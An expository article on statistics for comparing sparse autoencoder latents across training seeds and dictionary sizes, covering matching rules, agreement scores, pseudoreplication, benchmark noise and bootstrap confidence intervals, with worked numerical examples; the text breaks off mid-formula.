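# Statistical tests and confidence intervals for comparing sparse autoencoder features across seeds and dictionary sizes

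## Sparse autoencoders and the scores that compare their features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and each layer of a language model produces a vector of hundreds or thousands of them for every token (a word or a piece of a word). A single coordinate of such a vector seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Many directions on the list correspond to something recognisable, such as Arabic script or base64 strings, and interpretability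 researchers use them to find out what a model represents and sometimes to change what it does.

Training an SAE from different random starting numbers, or with a larger dictionary, produces a partly different list of directions. Claims that one training method gives better or more reproducible directions than another therefore depend on quantities that vary by chance between training runs. Confidence intervals and significance tests are meant to separate real differences from this variation. They are applied to scores, and the SAE literature has many scores with similar names but different meanings.

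### From activations to latents

Call the activation vector $x$ and let it have $d$ coordinates. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard SAE in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $n$ rows. Each row takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of $x$, after subtraction of a learned offset $b$. The bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the result up or down, and the function ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative value by zero. Out comes $z$, a list of $n$ nonnegative numbers, nearly all of them zero on any one token. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the original vector,

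$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$.

A latent is one of these $n$ components, with an activation $z_i$ on each token and a decoder direction $d_i$. A feature is a property of the model's representations that a latent may capture. Many papers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to forget that a latent may not capture any such property.

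The number of latents $n$, called the dictionary size or width, is usually much larger than $d$. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. With more directions than coordinates, the same $x$ can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so training has to favour sums with few terms. The usual measure of this sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one token.

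ReLU SAEs get their sparsity from a penalty. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. A larger $\lambda$ gives a lower L0, but researchers learn the exact L0 only after training. TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Makhzani and Frey, drop the penalty. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 at $k$ in advance. Both kinds can end up with dead latents, which never activate on any text. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE with them. Researchers comparing SAEs have to decide whether to count dead latents.

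A run is one SAE trained from start to finish with one random seed, and the recipe is everything else about the training: architecture, dictionary size, sparsity and data. The seed initializes the random number generator, which can set the initial weights, the order of the training batches, or both. Because the loss has many local optima, a different start can lead to a different dictionary. Published comparisons do not all vary the same thing. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, checked three papers and found that two varied the initial weights and kept the batch order fixed, while the third varied the batch order and started every decoder from identical directions. The runs in that third paper therefore agreed perfectly before the first training step. Sharing the batch order is a milder version of the same problem. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding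 Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same batch order for every seed and note that this probably made their runs easier to match.

### Matching two dictionaries

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, because the sum that defines $\hat{x}$ is the same in any order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Shuffling the rows of a trained SAE's encoder and rearranging the columns of its decoder to match leaves its function and its set of latents unchanged, but may move latent 5 to position 2,017. Comparing latent 5 of one run with latent 5 of another is therefore uninformative, and researchers have to match latents before comparing them. Length is also arbitrary in a ReLU SAE, where doubling a latent's encoder row and bias while halving its decoder column leaves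 the reconstruction unchanged. Most recipes remove this freedom by holding decoder columns to length one. The usual similarity measure ignores length anyway, since it is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The simplest rule is nearest-neighbour matching. For each latent in the first SAE, take whichever latent in the second has the highest cosine with it. The average of these best cosines is the mean maximum cosine,

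$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j),$$

with $d'_j$ for the directions of the second SAE. An early source for it is Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which used the score to check learned directions against the known ones behind a toy data set, and then to compare SAEs of different sizes. Nothing in the rule stops several latents from choosing the same partner. Nor is it symmetric. As *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* points out, comparing a 768-latent SAE with a 1,536-latent one yields 768 numbers in one direction, and the reverse comparison yields 1,536.

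One-to-one matching pairs each latent in one dictionary with its own partner in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying them all, in time that grows with the cube of the dictionary size. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, needed a few hours of processor time to match two dictionaries of 65,536 latents.

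A case small enough to do by hand shows how the rules can part ways. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, so that an angle describes each decoder direction. The first SAE has latents $u_1$, $u_2$, $u_3$ at 0°, 30° and 120°. The second has $v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$ at 10°, 80° and 125°. The cosines are:

| | $v_1$ (10°) | $v_2$ (80°) | $v_3$ (125°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ (0°) | 0.985 | 0.174 | −0.574 |
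| $u_2$ (30°) | 0.940 | 0.643 | −0.087 |
| $u_3$ (120°) | −0.342 | 0.766 | 0.996 |

Nearest-neighbour matching takes the largest entry in each row. It matches both $u_1$ and $u_2$ to $v_1$, matches $u_3$ to $v_3$, and leaves $v_2$ unmatched. The mean maximum cosine is (0.985 + 0.940 + 0.996)/3 = 0.974. Matching from the second SAE to the first, which takes the largest entry in each column, gives 0.916. One-to-one matching has six possible pairings. The best pairs $u_1$ with $v_1$, $u_2$ with $v_2$ and $u_3$ with $v_3$, for a total of 2.624 and a mean of 0.875. The second best, which pairs $u_2$ with $v_1$, totals only 2.110. The two rules therefore match $u_2$ to different latents. With a cutoff at cosine 0.7, all three latents of the first SAE have a match under the nearest-neighbour rule, but only two do under one-to-one matching.

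Neither answer is wrong. When a feature splits, $u_1$ and $u_2$ can be two narrow versions of what $v_1$ captures whole. The nearest-neighbour rule then matches both to $v_1$, while the one-to-one rule leaves one of them with a poor partner. The two rules seem to conflict rarely in real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran both rules on their SAEs and compared the sets of latents that found a match. The overlap (latents in both sets, divided by latents in either) was 0.978. Paulo and Belrose also found that the choice hardly changed their results. Both groups compared SAEs of equal size, so every latent could have its own partner.

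### What the agreement scores measure

An agreement score is a number for how similar the latents of two SAEs are. The mean maximum cosine is one. Song and colleagues propose the pairwise mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which starts from the one-to-one matching:

$$\mathrm{MCC}(D, D') = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})\big|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all pairings. With more than two runs they average over every pair of runs. Despite its name the score contains no correlation between activations, only cosines between directions. In the example it equals 0.875. The absolute value makes a direction count as identical to its exact opposite, a convention that suits methods whose coefficients can be negative. SAE activations cannot be, so two latents with opposite directions push the reconstruction opposite ways, and PW-MCC is generous to them. Other papers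 turn the scale round. Brzozowski and Chung report one minus the mean matched cosine as a distance, so that the same two dictionaries would score 0.125 and lower is better.

The shared fraction is the fraction of one SAE's latents that have a match in another SAE above a set similarity, often a cosine of 0.7. It is easier to picture than an average cosine but harder to compare between papers, because papers define a match differently. Gerasimov and colleagues count a latent as shared if its decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with any decoder direction in the other SAE. Paulo and Belrose match the encoder rows and the decoder columns separately, and count a latent as shared when both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Lim and colleagues compare three runs and call a latent stable when it has a match in both of the other runs.

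*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports both the looser and the stricter fraction for the same SAEs, and the two can differ widely. For one recipe on images of handwritten digits, 48% of latents had a decoder neighbour above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the strict test. On a small language model the gap was narrower, with under 10% meeting the looser criterion and under 2% the stricter one. The figures also depend on whether dead latents are included. For a digit recipe with a penalty on the weights, the strict fraction was 12.5% of all latents but 22.5% of those counted as alive. A shared fraction of 40% could therefore be high or low, depending on choices that abstracts seldom mention.

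All of these scores are computed from weights. Activation correlation is instead computed by running both SAEs on the same tokens and correlating the activations of a latent in one with those of a latent in the other. It also works where cosines are meaningless, such as between SAEs on two language models with unrelated coordinates. Bricken and colleagues used it to find, for each latent of an SAE on one small transformer, the most similar latent of an SAE on another transformer that had been trained from a different seed. The median correlation was 0.72.

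Latents with similar directions often behave similarly. Lim and colleagues correlated the activations of latents that had been matched by cosine and found a median of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match by cosine. But Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, built a case where latents with identical directions behave differently. Li copied an SAE on a vision model, left every decoder direction in place and shuffled the encoder rows among the latents. Each latent then had a partner with cosine exactly 1 that was active on different parts of the image. Li tested each pair by deleting one latent's contribution, deleting its partner's instead, and checking whether the model's output changed in the same way. No pair in the altered copy passed.

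Li also gives a formula for how far apart the contributions of two matched latents are at the layer where the SAE sits. Relative to the size of the first latent's contribution, the squared difference is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine of the two activation patterns over the tokens, and $r$ the size of the second pattern relative to the first. Take two latents with nearly parallel directions, $c = 0.95$, and equal size, $r = 1$. If their activation patterns agree equally well, the error is 0.195, inside the limit of 0.25 that Li set. If $\rho$ is only 0.5 the error is 1.05. A partner that never activated at all would have an error of 1, so this pair, which passes the usual decoder cutoff of 0.7 with ease, does slightly worse than no partner. *PhysSAE* gives directions and activations separately for this reason: *PhysSAE* (2026)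 reports the mean matched cosine between seeds and, next to it, the correlation of the activation maps.

### Scores of one run and scores of a pair

Researchers also score SAEs individually, most often on reconstruction. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) uses explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Probing accuracy measures whether the SAE has isolated a known concept. The researcher picks a labelled task, such as telling positive from negative reviews, fits simple classifiers that each use one latent's activation, and keeps the latent that does best. Gao and colleagues did this for 61 tasks, but scored the classifiers by loss rather than accuracy.

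Scores of this kind are computed from a single run. They do not require matching latents between runs, because the position of the best latent does not matter. An agreement score is computed from a pair of runs. Five runs of a recipe therefore yield five reconstruction errors but ten agreement scores, and each run contributes to four of the ten.

An SAE can score well on reconstruction and probing even when few of its latents match those of another SAE. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference at all three budgets, with a modest gap at 5 million. Probing with one latent was about as accurate on small budgets as on large ones, and sometimes more accurate. But for one recipe on the language model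 Gemma-2-2B, the fraction of latents with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million.

### Five runs of each recipe

An invented data set will serve to compare the statistical methods on the same numbers. Two recipes, A and B, train SAEs on the same layer of the same language model. Each recipe has five runs, all ten runs have different seeds, and the seed sets both the initial weights and the batch order. The score is probing accuracy on one fixed set of tasks, here in ascending order:

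| Recipe | Probing accuracy of the five runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.712, 0.718, 0.721, 0.725, 0.729 | 0.721 |
| B | 0.719, 0.727, 0.730, 0.734, 0.740 | 0.730 |

The mean of 0.721 is an *estimate*, a number computed from a sample to approximate one that nobody can observe, in this case the average accuracy over all the seeds recipe A might have had. The *standard error* is the standard deviation the estimate would have if we repeated the study many times. For a mean of independent runs, it is roughly the standard deviation of the runs divided by the square root of the number of runs, which gives 0.0065/√5 = 0.0029 for A and 0.0078/√5 = 0.0035 for B.

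A 95% *confidence interval* is a range produced by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The 95% is the method's long-run success rate, since any single interval either contains the true value or does not. The *null hypothesis* is the explanation being tested, in this case that both recipes' accuracies come from the same distribution and the labels A and B make no difference. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The *effect size* is the size of the difference, regardless of how strong the evidence for it is. B leads by 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points, which is about 1.25 times the standard deviation between runs.

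Jedryszek and Crook tested whether latents with better automatic explanations are also better for steering a model's output. The fitted slope for that relationship was 0.11 (standard error 0.06) for an ordinary SAE and 0.40 (standard error 0.12) for one with a penalty on its weights. The effect size is the difference between the slopes, 0.29, with a p-value of 0.027. They used one SAE of each kind, so the standard errors reflect variation across the sampled latents and prompts, but not across training runs.

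Scores vary between runs of both A and B. B scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairings of a B run with an A run. But A's best run, at 0.729, beats two of B's five, and a researcher who trained each recipe only once could have gotten that run and B's 0.719, then reported that A leads by one percentage point. B may be the better recipe, or it may have had luckier seeds.

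## What a result is meant to generalise over: runs, documents and latents

B's lead of 0.009 could support a claim about ten particular SAEs, about two recipes, or about SAEs in general. The *target of inference* is the set of cases a researcher wants the conclusion to hold for, and the *unit of replication* is what must be sampled again for a result to count as repeated. A correctly calculated confidence interval can still be irrelevant to the claim if it is computed over the wrong unit.

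### Two SAEs, two recipes, other models

The narrowest claim is that two trained SAEs differ on new text. For example, A's best run scored 0.729 and B's worst scored 0.719. To find out whether that gap would persist, a researcher scores the same two SAEs on new documents. The resulting interval is *conditional on the trained SAEs*, meaning that it accounts for new evaluation data but not retraining, which is sufficient for someone choosing between two downloaded SAEs.

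A claim that the recipes differ when SAEs are retrained is about SAEs that nobody has trained yet, so the researcher has to sample new training runs. If the claim should also hold beyond one test set, the researcher has to vary the documents too.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, make this distinction for language models, between an artifact (one trained model) and the procedure that produced it. In one experiment they compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 runs of each. One method gave an already trained BERT extra training on text with swapped pronouns, while the other used such text from the start. Their bias score, a correlation over 60 occupations, was lower for the second method (0.192 against 0.256). The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132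 when they resampled both. The 60 occupations contributed more uncertainty than the 25 runs, so runs are not always the main source of uncertainty.

The broadest claim is that the recipes differ on other models and layers. Its units are language models and layers, so adding seeds on one model does not help. Paulo and Belrose found that in SmolLM and GPT-2, but not in Pythia, SAEs on the feedforward parts shared more latents between seeds than SAEs on the residual stream, the running sum that each layer adds to. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents generally became more reproducible with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, but some Pythia settings broke the pattern. More runs on GPT-2 would not have revealed either exception. Layers of one model are also weaker evidence than separate models, because they are trained together and pass information to each other. Nobody draws language models at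 random from a population, so generalising to other models always rests partly on judgement.

### Pseudoreplication

An ecologist who warms one pond, leaves another alone and takes 500 water samples from each has 1,000 samples but only one pond per treatment. If the ponds differed beforehand, taking more samples will only measure that difference more precisely. Using these samples to test for an effect of warming would be *pseudoreplication*, which Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined as testing for a treatment effect when the treatments have no replicates or the replicates are not independent. He examined 176 experimental studies and found it in 27% of them. A University of Texas page quotes a definition of a true replicate as "the smallest experimental unit to which a treatment is independently applied". In a comparison of SAE recipes,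 the treatment is the recipe, and researchers apply it once per training run.

Latents are the easiest units to mistake for independent replicates, because there are so many of them. Suppose two runs of a recipe have 16,384 latents each, and 40% of the first run's latents have a match in the second. The usual formula for a proportion gives a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/16,384) = 0.0038, and so a 95% interval of about 39.3% to 40.7%. But the researcher counted every latent, so the shared fraction for this pair is known exactly. The interval also doesn't show how much the fraction would vary in a new pair of runs, because all 16,384 latents came from one training run. They share its initial weights and batch order, and they compete to reconstruct the same activations, so one unusual initialisation can change many of them together.

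Latents can be a legitimate unit when the claim is about one SAE and the researcher has scored only a sample of its latents, as with automatic interpretation, which is too expensive to run on every latent. The interval then reflects how much the result would vary with a different sample of latents from the same SAE.

Tokens also fail as independent samples because neighbouring tokens resemble each other. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) projected each token's activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it, and found that 500 preceding tokens explained up to 80% of its variance. Part of that would be expected by chance, since 500 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space would capture about 22% of the variance of an unrelated random vector, but the rest reflects substantial dependence between tokens.

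*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal along a latent's direction persists after the tokens that activate the latent, and fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) assumes that activations are sums of feature directions, and interprets the correlation between activations at two positions in a text as a measure of how much more often than chance the same features are present at both.

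Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such clusters. If $n$ tokens come in documents of $m$ tokens each, and the scores of two tokens from the same document have correlation $\rho$, the sample is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens. With 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens and a correlation of only 0.05, a million tokens are worth about 19,600. A standard error that ignores the clusters is then too small by a factor of seven. Making every document twice as long would raise the effective number only to about 19,800, whereas doubling the number of documents would double it. The document is therefore the safer unit.

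Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that worries about non-independent samples, and about samples too narrow for the hypothesis, come from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing and statistical independence. The objection is partly right for tokens, because dependent data are still usable and a researcher who estimates $\rho$ can correct for the dependence. But a single run contains no information about how much runs vary, so no correction can account for that variation.

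### Why more text cannot replace more runs

Suppose a researcher trains $R$ runs of a recipe, scores each on its own documents, $N$ in all, and averages. The variance of that average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}{N},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance between runs and $\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}$ the variance between documents within a run. More documents shrink the second term and leave the first alone.

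The benefit of more text runs out quickly, as some plausible numbers for recipe A show. We assume a standard deviation between runs of 0.006, slightly below the observed 0.0065. Each document is a single right-or-wrong classification, which has a standard deviation of about 0.45 at an accuracy of 0.72.

| Runs | Documents per run | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0154 |
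| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0075 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.0062 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0060 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.0052 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.0034 |

Five runs on 2,000 documents each give a more precise estimate of the recipe's accuracy than one run on a million. The single run's standard error cannot fall below 0.006, however many documents there are. A researcher with only one run cannot detect this limit and would calculate a standard error of 0.45/√1,000,000 = 0.00045, which is thirteen times too small.

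Researchers usually score all runs on the same documents. An unusually hard set of documents then lowers every run's score, and averaging over runs does not remove that error. This error matters less when comparing A with B, because documents that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, so much of the error cancels in the difference.

Estimating the two variances separately is seldom necessary. The spread of recipe A's five scores already includes the variation between seeds and any evaluation noise that differs from run to run. The standard error of 0.0029 computed from those scores therefore covers both, as long as the result is meant to generalise to new runs on the same tasks.

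### Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks

Researchers mostly guessed how large these sources of noise were until Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured them for SAEBench, the most widely used collection of SAE evaluations. To measure evaluation noise, he first ran each benchmark five times on one SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed. The SAE had about 65,000 latents and came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models.

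The *sparse probing* benchmark tests how well a few latents can classify text on 5 data sets, and *sae-probes* does the same on 113. *Autointerp* has one language model describe latents and a second predict from the descriptions where the latents are active. *RAVEL disentangle* measures whether latents can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) deletes latents to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) deletes latents to make the classifier for one category less accurate without harming the others. "Top-50" means the benchmark deletes 50 latents.

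| Benchmark | Standard deviation | Mean score | Deviation as share of mean | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.001 | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.002 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.008 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.009 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.010 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
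| TPP top-50 | 0.021 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.022 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |

The percentages exaggerate some of the contrasts. TPP top-50 has almost the same standard deviation as SCR top-500, but its percentage is much worse because its mean is close to zero. Three other SAEs, including one on GPT-2 and one on Llama 3.1, gave a broadly similar ranking. However, the standard deviations differed by up to about a factor of two, so Chanin advises recomputing them for a specific SAE when precision matters.

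The last column answers a practical question: if a researcher evaluates two SAEs once each, how far apart must their scores be? Call the standard deviation of one evaluation $\sigma$. The difference between two independent scores has variance $2\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ were known, 95% of chance differences would fall within $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 2.77\,\sigma$. But Chanin had only an estimate $s$ from five evaluations. He therefore replaced 1.96 by 2.776, the corresponding value of the *t*-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which allows for the error in $s$:

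$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2}\; s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

Repeating the evaluation lowers the threshold. With $S$ evaluations of each SAE, the formula becomes $t_{2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$, where $t_{2S-2}$ is the 95% value for $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. Chanin gives roughly $1.6\,s$ for three evaluations and $1.0\,s$ for five, but his formula yields $2.27\,s$ and $1.46\,s$, which are the figures to use.

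The same SAE file was evaluated every time, so $s$ measures only evaluation noise and cannot reflect what another training run would have scored. Suppose the probing accuracies of recipes A and B have the same noise as sae-probes, so the threshold for a difference is 0.008. A's best run beats B's worst by 0.010, even though B has the higher average across runs. We could then conclude that this SAE from A scores higher than that SAE from B, but not that recipe A is better.

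Comparing recipes requires the standard deviation between runs instead of $s$. Pooled over A and B, it is 0.0072 with eight degrees of freedom, and the multiplier is 2.306. With one run of each recipe, the two results would have to differ by 2.306 × √2 × 0.0072 ≈ 0.024, three times the threshold for evaluation noise. With five runs of each, the threshold drops to 0.0105, which is still larger than B's lead of 0.009.

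Chanin also measured the variation between runs. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which is trained so that shortened versions of its dictionary reconstruct the activations on their own. The variants differed only in how many shortened versions each training step used, from one to four. He trained each variant with three seeds and scored each of the twelve runs at several points during training. For every metric, he split the variance into shares due to the variant, the seed and changes between snapshots of one run.

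Only 7 of 34 metrics had a variant share above 0.20, Chanin's cutoff for a reliable signal. These were four basic measures (including reconstruction error), sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL disentangle. Another twelve gave weak evidence and fifteen gave none. For nine metrics, including SCR top-10, each of the three seeds had a different winning variant. Chanin notes that chance alone would produce three different winners about 38% of the time, so these nine cases illustrate the problem but don't add evidence for it. The variants were deliberately similar, and all were trained on one layer of one language model. Four SAEs that differed more in design were easier to tell apart, although he trained only one seed of each.

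The twelve retraining runs took about 36 hours on one H100 processor, while evaluating the snapshots of these and the four other SAEs took 500 to 650 hours.

### Checkpoints, data order and released SAEs

Chanin's panel raises a difficulty of its own, because nine of its scores for each metric come from snapshots of the same run. To find his cutoff of 0.20, he simulated 5,000 panels of pure noise in which the snapshots were independent of one another. Real snapshots share a seed and most of their training history. His published shares allow a stricter test with the run as the unit:

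$$F = \frac{3 \times \text{variant share}}{\text{seed share}}.$$

The factor 3 is the number of seeds averaged for each variant. If the variants did not differ, $F$ would exceed 4.07 in only 5% of panels. For sae-probes, $F$ is about 10 with one latent and 8 with five, so both results are significant at the 5% level. For RAVEL disentangle, the shares of 0.25 and 0.26 give an $F$ of 2.9, which is not significant.

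Changing the unit can also reveal a difference. TPP top-500 has a variant share of 0.05, which Chanin classes as no detectable signal. But its seed share is 0.01, which puts $F$ near 15, or at least 9 after allowing for rounding, and the same variant is best in all three seeds. Nearly all the metric's variance comes from change during training, which hid this small but consistent difference. The consistency does not make the metric valid, since TPP top-500 gets worse as an SAE trains.

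When retraining with new seeds is too expensive, snapshots can help identify noisy benchmarks, but they can understate the variation between seeds. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) make the best case for using snapshots this way. They trained language models with a billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, and compared the variation between those runs with the variation among the last checkpoints of a single run. Benchmarks that varied more among checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. But a high correlation does not mean that the amounts of variation are equal. In Chanin's panel, seeds account for 71% of the variance in sparse probing with one latent and snapshots for 24%, so a standard deviation taken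 from snapshots would be too small by a factor of about 1.7.

The population of runs a result applies to depends on what the seed varies. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with the same data order, so their unusually precise estimates of how often a latent reappears apply only to new initial weights with that order. If the seed changes both the weights and the data order, researchers can't tell which causes the variation, but the runs come closer to what another laboratory would get by following the same recipe. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, similarly found for machine learning in general that randomizing more sources of variation brought their estimate closer to the ideal one, which takes 51 times as much compute.

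A result can reverse if the runs hold fixed something that should vary. Archetypal SAEs restrict their decoder directions to weighted averages of reference points in the data. They had looked very stable in runs that all started from the same directions, but when Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs different random starts, they were less stable than ordinary TopK SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for TopK SAEs.

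Generalising over runs is hardest with released SAEs, since most users have one run and cannot train another. Even a large collection may not help. Paulo and Belrose learned from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed, so its SAEs on different layers are not independent draws and may agree partly because of the shared seed.

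A researcher can still compare a released SAE with several runs of another recipe. Sellam and colleagues recommend treating the single model as fixed, computing an interval for the recipe that has many runs, and reporting where the single model falls relative to it. When they did this with the original BERT, it scored within the range of their 25 runs on most tasks, but above all of them on one task and below all of them on another. Either chance or small differences in the training setup may explain those exceptions.

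Suppose B's best run, at 0.740, were a released SAE and the only one of its kind. If the scores of A's runs are normally distributed, a sixth run of A would have a 95% probability of scoring within 2.776 × 0.0065 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 0.020 of A's mean, or between 0.701 and 0.741. All of B's runs, including the released SAE, fall inside that range.

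## Bootstrap confidence intervals

The intervals so far have relied on formulas for the standard error of a mean. Many SAE scores, such as the correlation between two latents' activations or the ratio of two error rates, have no convenient formula. The bootstrap replaces the formula with computation. A researcher draws new samples from the observed one, recalculates the score for each, and uses the variation among the results to estimate how much the original score would vary if the study were repeated. This applies the plug-in principle, which is Efron and Tibshirani's term in *An Introduction to the Bootstrap* for using an estimate of the population in a calculation that requires the unknown population itself.

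### Resampling step by step

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, sets out a version for comparing two groups. For recipes A and B, with five runs each, the steps are:

1. Draw five runs from A's five with replacement, so that some runs may appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw five runs from B's five in the same way.
3. Subtract the mean of the A draws from the mean of the B draws.
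4. Repeat 10,000 times and keep every difference.

One draw from A might contain 0.712, 0.718 twice, 0.725 and 0.729, with a mean of 0.7204. One from B might contain 0.727 twice, 0.730 once and 0.740 twice, with a mean of 0.7328. The difference is 0.0124. The 10,000 differences form the *bootstrap distribution*, and their standard deviation is the *bootstrap standard error*, here 0.0041.

That distribution is centred on the observed difference of 0.009, which may be far from the true one. Resampling therefore indicates how precise the estimate is but cannot improve it. Drawing more resamples also doesn't make up for having few runs. Five runs allow only 126 different resamples, ignoring order, and extra repetitions just reduce the simulation noise. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 repetitions for routine use. About 15,000 give a 95% chance that the simulated error rate on each side of a 95% interval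 is within 10% of its exact value.

### Percentile, bootstrap-t and BCa intervals

The *percentile interval* is the middle 95% of the bootstrap distribution. With 10,000 differences in ascending order, it runs from roughly the 250th to the 9,750th. It needs no formula, and it can be longer on one side than the other, which suits skewed data. But Hesterberg shows that for a mean of skewed data, it has only about a third of the asymmetry it should. If a score is biased upward, the original estimate tends to be too high and the resampled estimates higher still, so the interval includes the bias twice.

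The *bootstrap-t interval* corrects for skewness more fully. For each resample, the researcher calculates a standard error as well as the score, and then the ratio

$$t^* = \frac{\hat\theta^* - \hat\theta}{\mathrm{SE}^*},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the observed result and the starred quantities come from the resample. In the resample above, the standard error is 0.0042, so $t^*$ is (0.0124 − 0.009)/0.0042 = 0.81. The 2.5% and 97.5% points of all these ratios, $q_{0.025}$ and $q_{0.975}$, replace the values from a printed *t* table:

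$$\big(\hat\theta - q_{0.975}\,\mathrm{SE},\;\; \hat\theta - q_{0.025}\,\mathrm{SE}\big).$$

The upper point sets the lower limit, because a resample far above the observed result corresponds to an observed result far above the truth. Hesterberg notes that Efron and Tibshirani consider the method well suited to means and medians but poor for a correlation coefficient. DiCiccio and Efron (1996) warn in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* that it can also be unstable and then produce very long intervals. For example, when a single recipe has five runs, one resample in 625 consists of the same run five times, which makes its standard error zero and the ratio infinite or undefined.

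The *BCa interval* (bias-corrected and accelerated) keeps the bootstrap distribution of the score itself but reads off different percentiles. Where the percentile interval would use the proportion $\alpha$, such as 0.025, BCa uses

$$\Phi\!\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 + z_\alpha}{1 - a\,(z_0 + z_\alpha)}\right),$$

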